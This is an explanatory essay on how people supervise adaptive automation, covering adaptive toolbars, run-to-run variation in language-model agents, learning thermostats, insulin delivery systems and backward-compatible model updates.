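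| | 50% accurate | 70% accurate | Random | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 197 s | 177 s | 186 s | 188 s |
| Use of the toolbar when it had the right button | 71% | 86% | 79% | 78% |
| Feeling of control (out of 7) | 3.80 | 4.66 | 3.73 | 4.73 |
| Frustration (out of 7) | 3.86 | 2.64 | 3.39 | 3.11 |

People finished about 10% faster with the more accurate toolbar. Predictability had no significant effect on their speed, but they felt more in control when they could predict the toolbar. Eleven of the 23 participants spontaneously described it as random, confusing or otherwise unpredictable after at least one of the random conditions. Even then, many assumed it was trying to guess what they needed.

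Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to affect satisfaction and toolbar use more than accuracy would. They concluded that a large gain in accuracy may be worth a loss of predictability but cannot fully make up for that loss, because the two affect different aspects of satisfaction.

This result is a useful warning against assuming that all variability is harmful, but it may not apply to someone supervising a car or a household robot. If the toolbar did not contain the right button, the user could see this at a glance and go to the ordinary menu, losing perhaps a second or two. A supervisor has to notice that the planner has gone wrong, and may have no equally easy way to correct it.

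A planner's predictability could greatly affect whether its supervisor notices mistakes. Suppose a predictable planner makes an error in 2% of tasks, and its supervisor misses 10% of those errors. In 1,000 tasks, two errors go unnoticed. A more accurate but less predictable planner might make an error in only 1% of tasks, but if the supervisor misses 30% of those errors, three go unnoticed. If the supervisor missed only 15%, the more accurate planner would be safer. These numbers are invented, and the toolbar experiment doesn't show which case is more realistic, because its users could hardly overlook a missing button.

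Greater accuracy also changed where people looked. In a small eye-tracking follow-up, people turned to the adaptive toolbar first 79% of the time when it was 70% accurate and 66% of the time when it was 50% accurate. This was sensible because the more accurate toolbar was more likely to help. But a driver who relies more on a better system may look at the road less, as the NTSB has warned, and so supervise the system less well.

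Each condition in the experiment also lasted only two and a half to five minutes. That is long enough for people to learn a rule about recently used buttons, but it provides little evidence of how they adapt to an unpredictable system over months.

### Language-model agents that vary from run to run

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses, at each step of a task, which tools to use, such as a search engine, a calendar or an email account. Like other planners, it behaves differently in different contexts, but its behaviour can also vary when the request and the circumstances are identical. One reason is that language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

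In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching for and combining information. Over the ten runs of a question, the models took between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied the least and Llama 3.1 70B the most, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in between.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six somewhat older models attempt 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and scheduling a meeting, ten times each. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same input. To score the similarity of two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tools into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. Tool sequences had an average score of 0.87. The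 details that the models gave to each tool, such as search terms and dates, were less consistent, averaging 0.69.

Vague requests made both kinds of variation worse. For requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the similarity of the tool sequences fell to 0.79, compared with 0.89 for clearer requests, and the similarity of the details fell to 0.52, compared with 0.72. This is discouraging for non-expert users if they tend to ask for things loosely, though learning to be specific may get them steadier behaviour.

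An average of 0.87 can include serious failures, as the household robot example shows. On Yagubyan's measure, the plan with sweeping scores 0.75 and the plan that takes out the rubbish first scores 0.5, so the measure is sensitive to order. The plan that leaves the back door unlocked all night scores 0.875, because it omits only one of the eight actions.

Yagubyan found that agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where their tool sequences were more consistent, and 61.2% where they were less consistent. Variation in the details was not clearly related to success. Much of it was trivial, such as a different spelling of the same search, but someone about to have an email sent in their name may care about wording that the scoring ignored.

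Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this setting wherever the model allowed it and ran 15 models five times on each task. Some tasks came from a simulated airline's customer service, and others were open-ended questions that required web browsing and work with files. The agents still behaved differently from run to run. Part of the explanation is that computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests a server is processing, so other customers' traffic is another input that even an attentive user cannot observe.

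The agents' choice of actions was more consistent than the order in which they took them. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, gives similarities of 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. A supervisor who has watched one run may therefore recognise most of the actions in the next but not know their order, which can matter for safety, as the unlocked door illustrates.

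Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each request as real users might, with abbreviations, typing errors and sentence fragments. Depending on the model, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. Most leading models handled reworded customer service requests well, but several did markedly worse on the open-ended tasks, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to an entirely different search.

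The rewording scores measure only whether the agent still succeeded, so they may miss changes in how it did the task. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy when the researchers reworded the requests. But Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a similarity of only about 0.82 in the order of its actions, even when the request stayed the same.

More capable models will not necessarily be more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose rapidly, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This may be because larger models can do a task in more ways. The newest models in the study came out in spring 2026, so the findings may not apply to later ones.

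None of these studies had a person supervise the agent, so they measure variation in its behaviour but not surprise. A user who only wants the answer may never notice that the agent took different steps to reach it. The variation matters more to someone who has to decide, halfway through an unfamiliar sequence of steps, whether to let the agent continue.

Variation between runs can also be a sign that an answer may be wrong. In Mehta's study, agents answered 82–87% of questions correctly when they took at most two different routes in ten runs, but only 41–65% when they took four or more. Harder questions accounted for much of the gap. For three of the four models, an agent that answered only when three runs agreed was right 87–88% of the time, compared with 74–82% for a single run. However, it left about 40% of the questions unanswered. Agreement did not guarantee a correct answer, since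 the agents were consistently wrong on 5.5–10% of questions.

Repeating a request to check for consistency works better for questions than for actions. An agent can look up an answer three times before giving it, but it cannot test an email by sending it three times. Before acting, it would have to draft several plans and compare them.

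## When the planner learns from the person supervising it

When supervisors correct a planner that learns from them, they also change what it will do later. Someone who turns down a learning thermostat on a Tuesday evening gives it both a command for that evening and an example of what to do on other evenings, though they may have meant only the command. The thermostat records the day, time and temperature, none of which shows whether the change was meant for one night or for good.

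Designers have to choose a rule for guessing whether a user's change is meant to last, and any rule will sometimes be wrong. A thermostat that copies every change into its schedule will include those made for a party or a bout of flu. If it waits until the user has made the same change three days running, it will ignore most one-off events, but someone who starts a new job will get up in a cold house three times. Even after three days, it can't distinguish a new job from a guest's visit if both lead to the same changes.

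The supervisor's mental model therefore has to include what the system will infer from a correction, as well as what the correction does now.

### A thermostat and a visiting daughter

The Nest, released in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the US to use machine learning. It took about a week to build a schedule from the temperatures people set, and then kept adjusting it. A separate function, Auto-Away, changed the temperature if a motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours.

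Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought a Nest. Ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks. One man was happy with his Nest in February 2012 but was thinking of removing it by August. His family had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who had come to stay and disliked the heat, and the Nest treated this as something they would want every day. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. He also complained that it "doesn't tell you what it is doing", which is close to the first question Wiener's pilots asked about their cockpits.

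One household's Nest learned too readily, but another user complained that theirs didn't keep a setting long enough. This person had set 75°F for the evening, found that the Nest went back to a different temperature, and called it "arrogant".

Nine people said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight said its learning did not work well. Many of the nine kept regular hours or a steady temperature. That makes sense, because when every day is much the same, a command for today is also a good example for tomorrow.

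The sample was unusual. The main user was a man in 18 of the 19 households, and most participants were technically skilled, fairly affluent and keen on new gadgets. They were probably better able than most owners to work out what the Nest was doing, though they may also have given it more misleading input by playing with it. The study covers the first version of an early product, and later versions learn differently.

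### Three warm evenings

A small invented example shows how a short visit can outlast the visitor. Suppose a thermostat stores one temperature for the evening, and each time somebody changes the setting by hand, the stored value moves half-way towards the new one:

new stored value = old stored value + ½ × (manual setting − old stored value).

The household likes 20°C. A guest who likes 24°C stays for three evenings.

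| Evening | Temperature at the start | Manual setting | Stored for the next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, guest present | 20 | 24 | 22 |
| 2, guest present | 22 | 24 | 23 |
| 3, guest present | 23 | 24 | 23.5 |
| 4, guest gone | 23.5 | 20 | 21.75 |
| 5 | 21.75 | 20 | 20.9 |
| 6 | 20.9 | None | 20.9 |

On the fourth evening, the planner heats the house to 23.5°C, a temperature nobody has asked for. A family member who was away during the visit could not guess why. By the sixth evening, the error is less than a degree, so nobody corrects it and the house stays slightly too warm from then on.

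Slower learning would limit the damage. If the stored value moved only a tenth of the way each time, it would reach 21.1°C by the end of the visit. But if the household's own taste changed from 20°C to 24°C, they would have to correct the thermostat on 14 evenings to bring the stored value within a degree of 24°C, compared with two under the half-way rule.

Two people with different tastes can keep the stored temperature changing indefinitely under the half-way rule. Suppose they are at home on alternate evenings, and one always sets 20°C and the other 23°C. The stored value ends up switching between 21°C and 22°C, so each person arrives to find the house two degrees from what they want, however often they correct it.

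Nest did not publish its algorithm, which certainly differs from this one. For example, Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule*, a help page for older models, states that the schedule uses only temperatures that a person has set at least once. A real Nest would not have scheduled 23.5°C, which no one had set, but it could have kept the guest's 24°C.

### The same turn of the ring

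According to the help page, the thermostat at first adds every adjustment to its schedule, but once the initial learning is complete, an adjustment has to occur on more than one day to have an effect. According to Google Nest's *An introduction to learning*, if the owner switches learning off, a new temperature lasts only until the next scheduled change, and the thermostat does not add it to the schedule however often the owner repeats it.

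Turning the ring can therefore have three different long-term effects, depending on the thermostat's learning state. These states are modes, as in cockpits and cars, and the move from early to later learning is an indirect mode change. An owner who experiments in the first week could correctly conclude that one turn is enough to teach the thermostat, but this would no longer be true a month later. The room warms in the same way each time, so the owner will not see the difference until another day.

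Yang and Newman suggested letting users flag a change as an exception, so that the system would obey it without learning from it. They acknowledged that people may not know at the time that a change is exceptional. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes a related feature on the current Nest, with three settings: the thermostat can change the schedule by itself and notify the user, suggest changes for the user to accept or reject, or leave the schedule alone. With suggestions, the user adjusts the temperature and separately approves any change to the schedule. This removes much of the ambiguity about which adjustments the thermostat should learn from, if people read the suggestions.

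### Workarounds and fading attention

Many of the people Yang and Newman interviewed changed their behaviour to suit the Nest. One man adjusted it constantly in the first week because it was fun, then found that it had learned a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased the schedule and afterwards made no more than three changes a day. Another man set the schedule by hand because he thought his family chose wasteful temperatures and did not want the Nest to learn from them.

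These workarounds relied on guesses about the algorithm, and some of the guesses failed. The man who had erased his schedule later found that the Nest no longer learned from him, and assumed that this was his fault. Another man noticed that Auto-Away had stopped coming on and suspected that he had taught it not to by telling it too often that he was still at home. Months later, he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement. When a device learns, its owners can always suspect that they taught it badly, even if the real cause is something else, such as where it is mounted.

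Checking the thermostat's schedule became a new household chore. *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) describes an owner who set 75°F on a Wednesday at 4:30 and found that the thermostat had added the setting to the other four weekdays. He looked at the schedule occasionally to undo such additions. But when the researchers returned to nine of the households 12 to 21 months after installation, many people could not remember when they had last checked.

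In four of the nine households, people were surprised to learn during the interview what their Nest had been doing. One man left home for a weekend and saw on his phone that the thermostat was in Away mode, but it later cooled the empty house. In another home, one of the two thermostats had no schedule, although its learning feature was on. The residents hadn't noticed anything wrong, and probably wouldn't have without the interview.

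When a planner learns from its supervisor's corrections, it is hard to interpret their absence. *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (Nest Labs, 2014) explains that the company's redesigned thermostat algorithm took a lack of interaction as a sign that the user was satisfied with the temperature. That is sometimes right, but people who are out, asleep or no longer paying attention don't make corrections either.

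Later research on thermostats has focused on energy rather than users' understanding. In a three-month pilot study of 39 homes, *ThermoCoach*, a University of Virginia thesis, found that recommending schedules to residents cut energy costs by 5%, while the Nest's schedules raised costs. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) analysed almost four million events from smart thermostats in general and found that users' behaviour reduced the savings engineers had predicted. Neither study shows how often owners misunderstand the thermostat's learning, so the best evidence is still a small study of early buyers.

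### What an insulin system learns

A wrong guess by a thermostat makes a home less comfortable and wastes some money. People with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin to control their blood glucose, and too much can make it fall dangerously low. An automated insulin delivery system has a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that adjusts the dose every few minutes. Patients supervise it, or their parents do if they are young children.

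The closed-loop insulin systems on sale are hybrids (Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton, 2024, *Closed-loop systems*). They adjust insulin by themselves between meals and overnight, but the user has to announce meals, usually by entering the amount of carbohydrate, because insulin under the skin takes effect too slowly for the algorithm to catch up after a meal. The user also maintains the equipment and deals with illness and exercise.

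All these systems respond to glucose from minute to minute, but they differ in what they learn over days:

| System | What it learns from past use |
|---|---|
| CamAPS FX | Insulin needs overall, at different times of day and after meals |
| MiniMed 780G | Total daily insulin and how strongly the user responds to it |
| Omnipod 5 | A new background rate each time the user changes the pump, normally every three days |
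| Control-IQ | Nothing; it works from settings that the user or clinic enters |

Adolfsson, Hanas and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, describe how these differences affect what users can do. During illness, a Control-IQ user can switch to a stronger profile prepared in advance, while a CamAPS FX user can lower the glucose target.

Here too, a manual dose can both correct current blood sugar and affect later automated dosing. According to the German and Austrian diabetes societies' guideline *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports*, the Omnipod 5 calculates its background rate from the insulin it has recently delivered, including the doses users give themselves. Someone who gives many extra doses this week may therefore get more background insulin next week, even if they only wanted to correct a few badly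 estimated meals. The same habit would not change Control-IQ's settings, so advice from a friend with a different pump could be wrong.

### Watching closely without interfering

Lawton, Blackburn and colleagues (2019), in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, interviewed ten adults, five adolescents and nine parents before they began using a learning insulin system in a trial and again three months later. Most described a probationary period of several weeks in which they checked the system's graphs constantly. One adult checked them about every five minutes in the first week.

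Some realised afterwards that their own corrections had interfered with the system. One parent had kept intervening because her child's glucose seemed to be heading too low, and found that the system did much better when she stopped. Another parent had not understood why his son's glucose kept dropping when the school holidays began. He later learned that the system relied on about three days of past data, so it was still dosing for school days. After that he could tell a slow adjustment from a fault. *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes* (Burnside, Haitana and colleagues, 2023) covers ten users of an open-source system, some of whom admitted to overriding it and thought in hindsight that this had been counterproductive.

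Nefs (2022), in *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes Care*, concludes from such research that users need to refrain from micromanaging while the algorithm learns, and sometimes let it deal with rising or falling glucose more slowly than they would. She also points out that the technology is far from perfect and that users must stay vigilant. Doing both is difficult because stepping in too early may delay the learning that would have made stepping in unnecessary, while waiting too long may put the user in danger. A driver who takes the wheel too early, by contrast, usually loses only a little convenience.

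Some corrections clearly help. One adult in Lawton and colleagues' study would see his glucose rising, remember a biscuit or cream cake that he had not entered, and take an extra dose. The sensor could not detect what he had eaten. The parent who reacted to a falling line on the graph, however, was using the same data as the algorithm. A reasonable rule of thumb for non-expert users may be to intervene mainly when they have information the system lacks. Dangerously low glucose is an exception because it needs immediate treatment, whatever the effect on the system's learning.

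Users also give their systems false information. Nefs describes people entering carbohydrates they have not eaten to get more insulin, and suspects that this is common because they hesitate to tell their doctors. Two adults in Burnside and colleagues' study did this, and both needed unusually large amounts of insulin. It may work at the time, but an algorithm that learns from meals, as CamAPS FX does, could also use the false entry in calculating later doses.

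People would have less reason for such tricks if they could tell the system what was going on. Several participants in Lawton and colleagues' study wanted this, and one suggested a button for unusually busy or lazy days, similar to the exception flag Yang and Newman proposed for thermostats. CamAPS FX now has a "Boost" mode, which raises automatic insulin delivery by about 35% for a limited time and stops when glucose reaches its target. It also has an "Ease off" mode that reduces delivery.

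*Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery* (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022) compared days with and without Boost for 76 users aged 1 to 80. Glucose was low for 3.2% of the time on Boost days and 3.3% on other days, so the extra insulin did not appear to cause more lows. Glucose was high for longer on Boost days, presumably because people used the mode when their glucose was high. The study did not test whether Boost improved glucose control, and it did not report whether the algorithm leaves Boost periods out of its learning.

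### Dropping out of automation

The first commercial systems took a lot of work to use. Kadiyala and colleagues report that people using the MiniMed 670G, a first-generation device, spent 63% to 90% of the time in automated mode, and attribute this to usability problems. Nefs found that up to a third of users of a first-generation system had stopped using the algorithm altogether within three to six months. Their reasons included technical frustrations, unexpectedly hard work and disappointing results.

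Use could also decline gradually. *Evaluation of real-life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children and adolescents, who spent 78% of the time in automated mode after four weeks but only 63% after six months. Ten eventually gave it up. These percentages do not distinguish between switches to manual mode that the device forced and those that people chose.

*Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* reports that automation was on 94% of the time among 4,120 users of the newer MiniMed 780G. It went off 0.9 times a week on average, and the system itself triggered 0.4 of those exits, or about one every two and a half weeks. In a trial of MiniMed's advanced system, *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System Pivotal Trial*, participants had 1.2 exits a week, about a quarter of them overnight. Common causes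 included expired sensors and overdue calibrations.

This kind of exit is an indirect mode change that can happen while the supervisor is asleep. It is now much less of a burden, partly because newer systems correct high glucose automatically and need less attention. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New-Onset Type 1 Diabetes* reports that children who had just developed diabetes spent a median of 97% of their first three months with the Omnipod 5 in automated mode. Early drop-out rates are therefore a poor guide to current devices.

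The health benefits are substantial. Kadiyala and colleagues cite pooled trials in which automated systems increased the time glucose stayed within the target range by about 10 percentage points, or 2.4 hours a day, without increasing severe lows. A review of more than 170,000 people outside trials found a similar gain. In *Long-term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents*, time in range rose from 67% to 76% when 111 young people switched to automatic mode, and it held steady over follow-up of up to two years.

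The confusion that Lawton and colleagues describe is therefore a drawback of a treatment that works well and that most of their participants were enthusiastic about. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from learning. Control-IQ does not learn, yet trials found that it produced improvements comparable to those of systems that do, and Kadiyala and colleagues knew of no randomised trials that compared the systems directly.

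### When both sides adapt

Some participants told Lawton and colleagues that in the first weeks they were getting to know the system while it was calibrating itself to them. The user may then be judging the system by behaviour that is still changing, while the system learns from corrections that are partly reactions to its own mistakes.

The half-way thermostat shows how this can go wrong. Suppose it has stored 22°C and the household wants 20°C. They have noticed that it moves only half-way, so they set it to 18°C at night, and the next evening it starts at 20°C. Now suppose the designers have made the thermostat copy settings in full once a household has corrected it often enough. The next time it is two degrees too warm, the household sets 18°C and gets 18°C the following evening. They then exaggerate in the other direction, set 22°C and get 22°C. The temperature will keep swinging between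 18°C and 22°C for as long as the household and the thermostat each use a method that suited the other's earlier behaviour.

Nest Labs had a milder form of this problem. In early trials, it gave users a ready-made starting schedule, and they adjusted it so vigorously that their final schedules used more energy than if they had started with none. When the company later simulated its new algorithm on real preferences, it chose data from people who had switched the learning off soon after installation, because other users' adjustments might have been responses to the schedule the thermostat had learned.

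Users may find it equally hard to tell what has changed in the machine. In a six-week trial, Nest Labs told all participants they were getting a new learning algorithm but gave half the old one. In that half, 36% said they preferred the new version and 14% preferred the previous one, although the algorithm was the same. The survey measured preference rather than understanding, but it suggests that users' impressions of how a thermostat learns can be unreliable.

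People can also adapt by losing skills. Nefs reports that some users who relied on an insulin algorithm forgot routine tasks or became worse at counting carbohydrates, and that some worried about having to manage alone if it failed. Losing skills does no visible harm while the automation is on, but it makes an unexpected return to manual mode harder.

Mutual adaptation often becomes stable. Most insulin users eventually find a way of working with their system, according to Nefs, and several of Lawton and colleagues' participants said that understanding how it learned had helped them stop interfering. It probably helps if either the user or the system stops adjusting to the other for a while. Users do this when they follow the advice not to micromanage, and an older Nest does some of it by ignoring one-off changes after the first weeks. A householder who waits may have a few chilly evenings,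 but a parent has to watch a child's glucose drift and judge whether the algorithm is still learning or has got the dose wrong.

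## When an update replaces behaviour the user has learned

A planner that learns from its user tends to change gradually, but an update from the maker can change it overnight for every owner. A supervisor who has learned where the old version fails can do worse with a new version that fails less often but in different places.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge. The program is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may go on accepting its advice in the cases where it is now wrong.

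### Ten situations and three drivers

The same thing could happen in a car. Suppose a Level 2 system meets ten situations, all equally common:

| Situation | Old version steers correctly | New version steers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Dry motorway | Yes | Yes |
| Wet motorway | Yes | Yes |
| Gentle bend | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Night, clear markings | Yes | Yes |
| Tunnel | Yes | No |
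| Bridge | Yes | No |
| Worn markings | No | Yes |
| Roadworks | No | Yes |
| Sharp bend | No | Yes |

The old version is right in seven situations and the new one in eight, but whether the update helps a driver depends on what that driver has learned.

Ana knows the old version's limits exactly. She lets the car steer in the seven situations it can handle and steers herself in the other three, so its failures never affect her. After the update, she still relies on it in tunnels and on bridges, where it now fails. She also keeps steering through roadworks herself, so she gains nothing from the improvements.

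Ben dislikes tunnels and bridges and has always steered there himself. Otherwise he does the same as Ana, and the update makes no difference to him.

Carla relies on the car everywhere. It used to fail her in three situations and now fails her in two, so she is better off, though still not safe.

An incompatible update does the most harm to people who learned the old version well. Many owners know little about their cars' limits, so the people who learned the old version well may be a minority. For the rest, accuracy matters more than compatibility.

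### Defining a compatible update

Bansal and colleagues define two kinds of compatible update from an old version *h*₁ to a new version *h*₂. Let *m*(*x*) mean that the user trusts the system in situation *x*, and let *A*(*x*, *u*) mean that *u* is an appropriate action in *x*.

An update is locally compatible with a user's mental model if, for every *x*,

*m*(*x*) and *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) together imply *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)).

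In words, wherever the user trusted the system and the old version was right, the new version is right too. An update is globally compatible if, for every *x*,

*A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) implies *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)).

Global compatibility is defined without reference to the user, so a globally compatible update is locally compatible for everyone. It is the more practical goal for a maker with a million customers, because the maker cannot track each customer's mental model.

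The update in the table is locally compatible for Ben but not for Ana. It isn't locally compatible for Carla either, although it benefits her, because she trusted the car in tunnels and it now fails there.

Few real updates are globally compatible, so Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score. It is the measure of update compatibility used here, the share of cases the old version handled correctly that the new version also handles correctly:

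*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) · *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)) / Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)),

where *A* counts as 1 if the action is appropriate and 0 if it is not. In the table, the old version was right in seven situations and both versions were right in five, so the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. The three situations in which the old version failed do not affect it.

Two versions with the same accuracy can have different scores. Another new version that kept all seven old successes and added one would also be right in eight situations, but it would score 1.

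The score counts every case equally, so a new error while parking lowers it as much as a new error at 70 mph. It also classes each action only as right or wrong. If an update makes a household robot take out the rubbish first instead of last, both orders may be right, so the robot could keep a perfect score even though the change surprises its owner.

### An experiment with an update halfway through

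Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates in an online game with paid workers. Each worker judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so workers could not become good at the task itself, but they could learn when Marvin made mistakes. For example, it might be wrong about objects that were both blue and square.

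For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's advice or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted would earn on average

0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 3.2 − 3.2 = 0 cents per round.

Always pressing "compute" also earned nothing. To make money, workers had to learn when to trust Marvin, and a worker who learned this perfectly would average 3.2 cents per round.

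The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% in one of three ways:

- **Same error boundary:** Marvin's mistakes remained confined to the same kind of object.
- **Compatible error boundary:** Marvin's mistakes were confined to a narrower group, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares.
- **Incompatible error boundary:** Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it had previously judged correctly.

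The compatible update improved the joint performance of worker and AI. With the incompatible update, they did worse than if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because workers had to learn a new pattern of errors. The update disrupted performance, which then stabilised.

The payoffs help explain this result. A worker with perfect knowledge of the new Marvin would average 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents per round, only 0.2 cents more than before. But each time a worker trusts advice that used to be right and is now wrong, they lose 16 cents instead of gaining 4, a difference of 20 cents. If this happens on 1% of objects, it costs 0.2 cents per round, which cancels the update's maximum gain. Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes work. The same update would do less harm in a task with smaller penalties.

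### Training a new version to keep old successes

Developers usually train a new version to be as accurate as possible, regardless of which cases the old one got right. To see how compatible such versions are, Bansal and colleagues trained an early version of a prediction program on 200 examples and a later version on 5,000. They did this for three problems: whether an offender would commit another crime, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in hospital.

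The later versions were better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a simple statistical model that predicted hospital deaths. Its new version was wrong in 60% of the cases the old version had got right. A program trained on 200 examples is probably right by luck fairly often, so updates to a mature product might introduce fewer of these errors.

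Their remedy is to penalise new errors during training. Let *L* be the ordinary loss, a number that grows as the new version gives less probability to the correct answer *y*. They add a second term, called dissonance:

*L*c = *L* + λ × *D*, where *D* = *L* if *h*₁(*x*) = *y*, and *D* = 0 otherwise.

The weight λ determines how much compatibility matters. Suppose λ is 2 and the new version gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, so that *L* is about 0.69. The total loss stays at 0.69 if the old version got this case wrong, but triples to about 2.08 if the old version got it right. Training therefore does more to preserve the old version's correct answers.

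Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities. This worked less well, partly because imitation can reproduce the old version's mistakes. With the penalty on new errors, developers could generally gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy noticeably.

### Updates to language models

Later researchers have found the same problem in language models, where they call a newly wrong answer a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small, freely downloadable models on six tests. Their main measure is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong, which is 1 minus the compatibility score. These are some of their results:

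| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Old correct answers lost | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Academic multiple choice | +2.1 | 29.3% | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School maths | +3.1 | 2.6% | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Harder maths | +23.6 | 20.0% | 0.80 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Harder maths | +1.8 | 55.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Short programs | +15.0 | 12.9% | 0.87 |

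An update's gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much the update breaks. On the multiple-choice test of 3,000 questions, Qwen3 correctly answered about 430 questions that Qwen2.5 had missed, but it missed 365 that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, for a net gain of about 60.

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses that no user would have learned to rely on. On multiple-choice questions, the losses occurred mostly where the old model had low confidence. This pattern was weaker in maths and weaker still in programming, so luck probably doesn't explain all the losses. The newest model in the study came out in April 2025, and larger or newer models may lose fewer answers.

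The instructions people give a model also affect how much an update breaks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, a 2026 paper on models that judge search results, reports that moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of correct judgments with one set of instructions but only 11.5% with another. Returning to an older version can also lose correct judgments. With one set of instructions, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of them, while moving back lost 21.8%. A maker that withdraws a bad update may therefore cause new problems for people who have already adjusted to the update.

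Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue in *MUSCLE* that developers should also count cases where the two versions are wrong in different ways, because users may have learned to cope with the old mistakes. A driver who knows that the car drifts left on a certain bend can be ready to correct it, but would be badly prepared if it began to drift right. The compatibility score would not count this change.

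The method adds a small trained component to the new model. During training, wherever the combined model predicts the next piece of text correctly, it learns to match the new version, and elsewhere it learns to match the old one. This reduced negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

Another approach is to keep the old version running and send it the cases that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of cases in three combinations of update and test, and it clearly improved accuracy in only one. It could also create a hidden mode for the supervisor, because the system would switch between two versions that behave differently.

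Small losses in accuracy can add up over a long sequence of actions. Suppose a household robot's plan has eight actions, and after an update each still has a 98% chance of being right. If errors are independent, all eight will be right only about 85% of the time.

### Whether users notice an unannounced change

An update would do less harm if users noticed it and became more careful. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested this with 252 people, who used facial recognition to look for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, each with either a Microsoft model from 2017 or its 2021 successor, chosen at random. Participants were not told which model they were using, and from the second search onwards they judged whether it had changed since the previous search.

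Participants judged correctly whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and in 62% of cases where it had not. Yet the old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one about 20. Participants relied mainly on how accurate the results seemed, which also depended on the portrait.

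People who had used one model for years would probably be better at noticing a change than people with a few minutes' experience. But the participants were asked about a change after every search, while an owner has to think of the possibility unprompted. Users' impressions seem to be weak evidence of what has changed, as they were in Nest Labs' trial, where people preferred a "new" algorithm that was really the old one.

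A driver can't tell from one strange manoeuvre whether an update has changed how the car behaves, because a car can behave inconsistently without any update. *Evaluating Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* reports that behaviour varied both between cars and within the same car, and warns that over-the-air updates may introduce hidden safety problems.

In a University of Waterloo thesis, Murat Dikmen surveyed Tesla drivers and found that most checked several sources of information when their car received a software update, although they did not use the owner's manual. The surveyed drivers were early adopters, and later buyers may be less curious.

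### Drivers who have to learn a new version

The Marvin experiment is good evidence that an incompatible update can make people and automation perform worse as a team, but supervising a car is different. Marvin classified one object at a time, and the worker learned the result immediately, so the disruption was temporary. A wrong decision cost 16 cents, and the worker could always press "compute" to get the right answer. A driver may drive for months before meeting a situation that reveals the change, and the first mistake may cause a crash.

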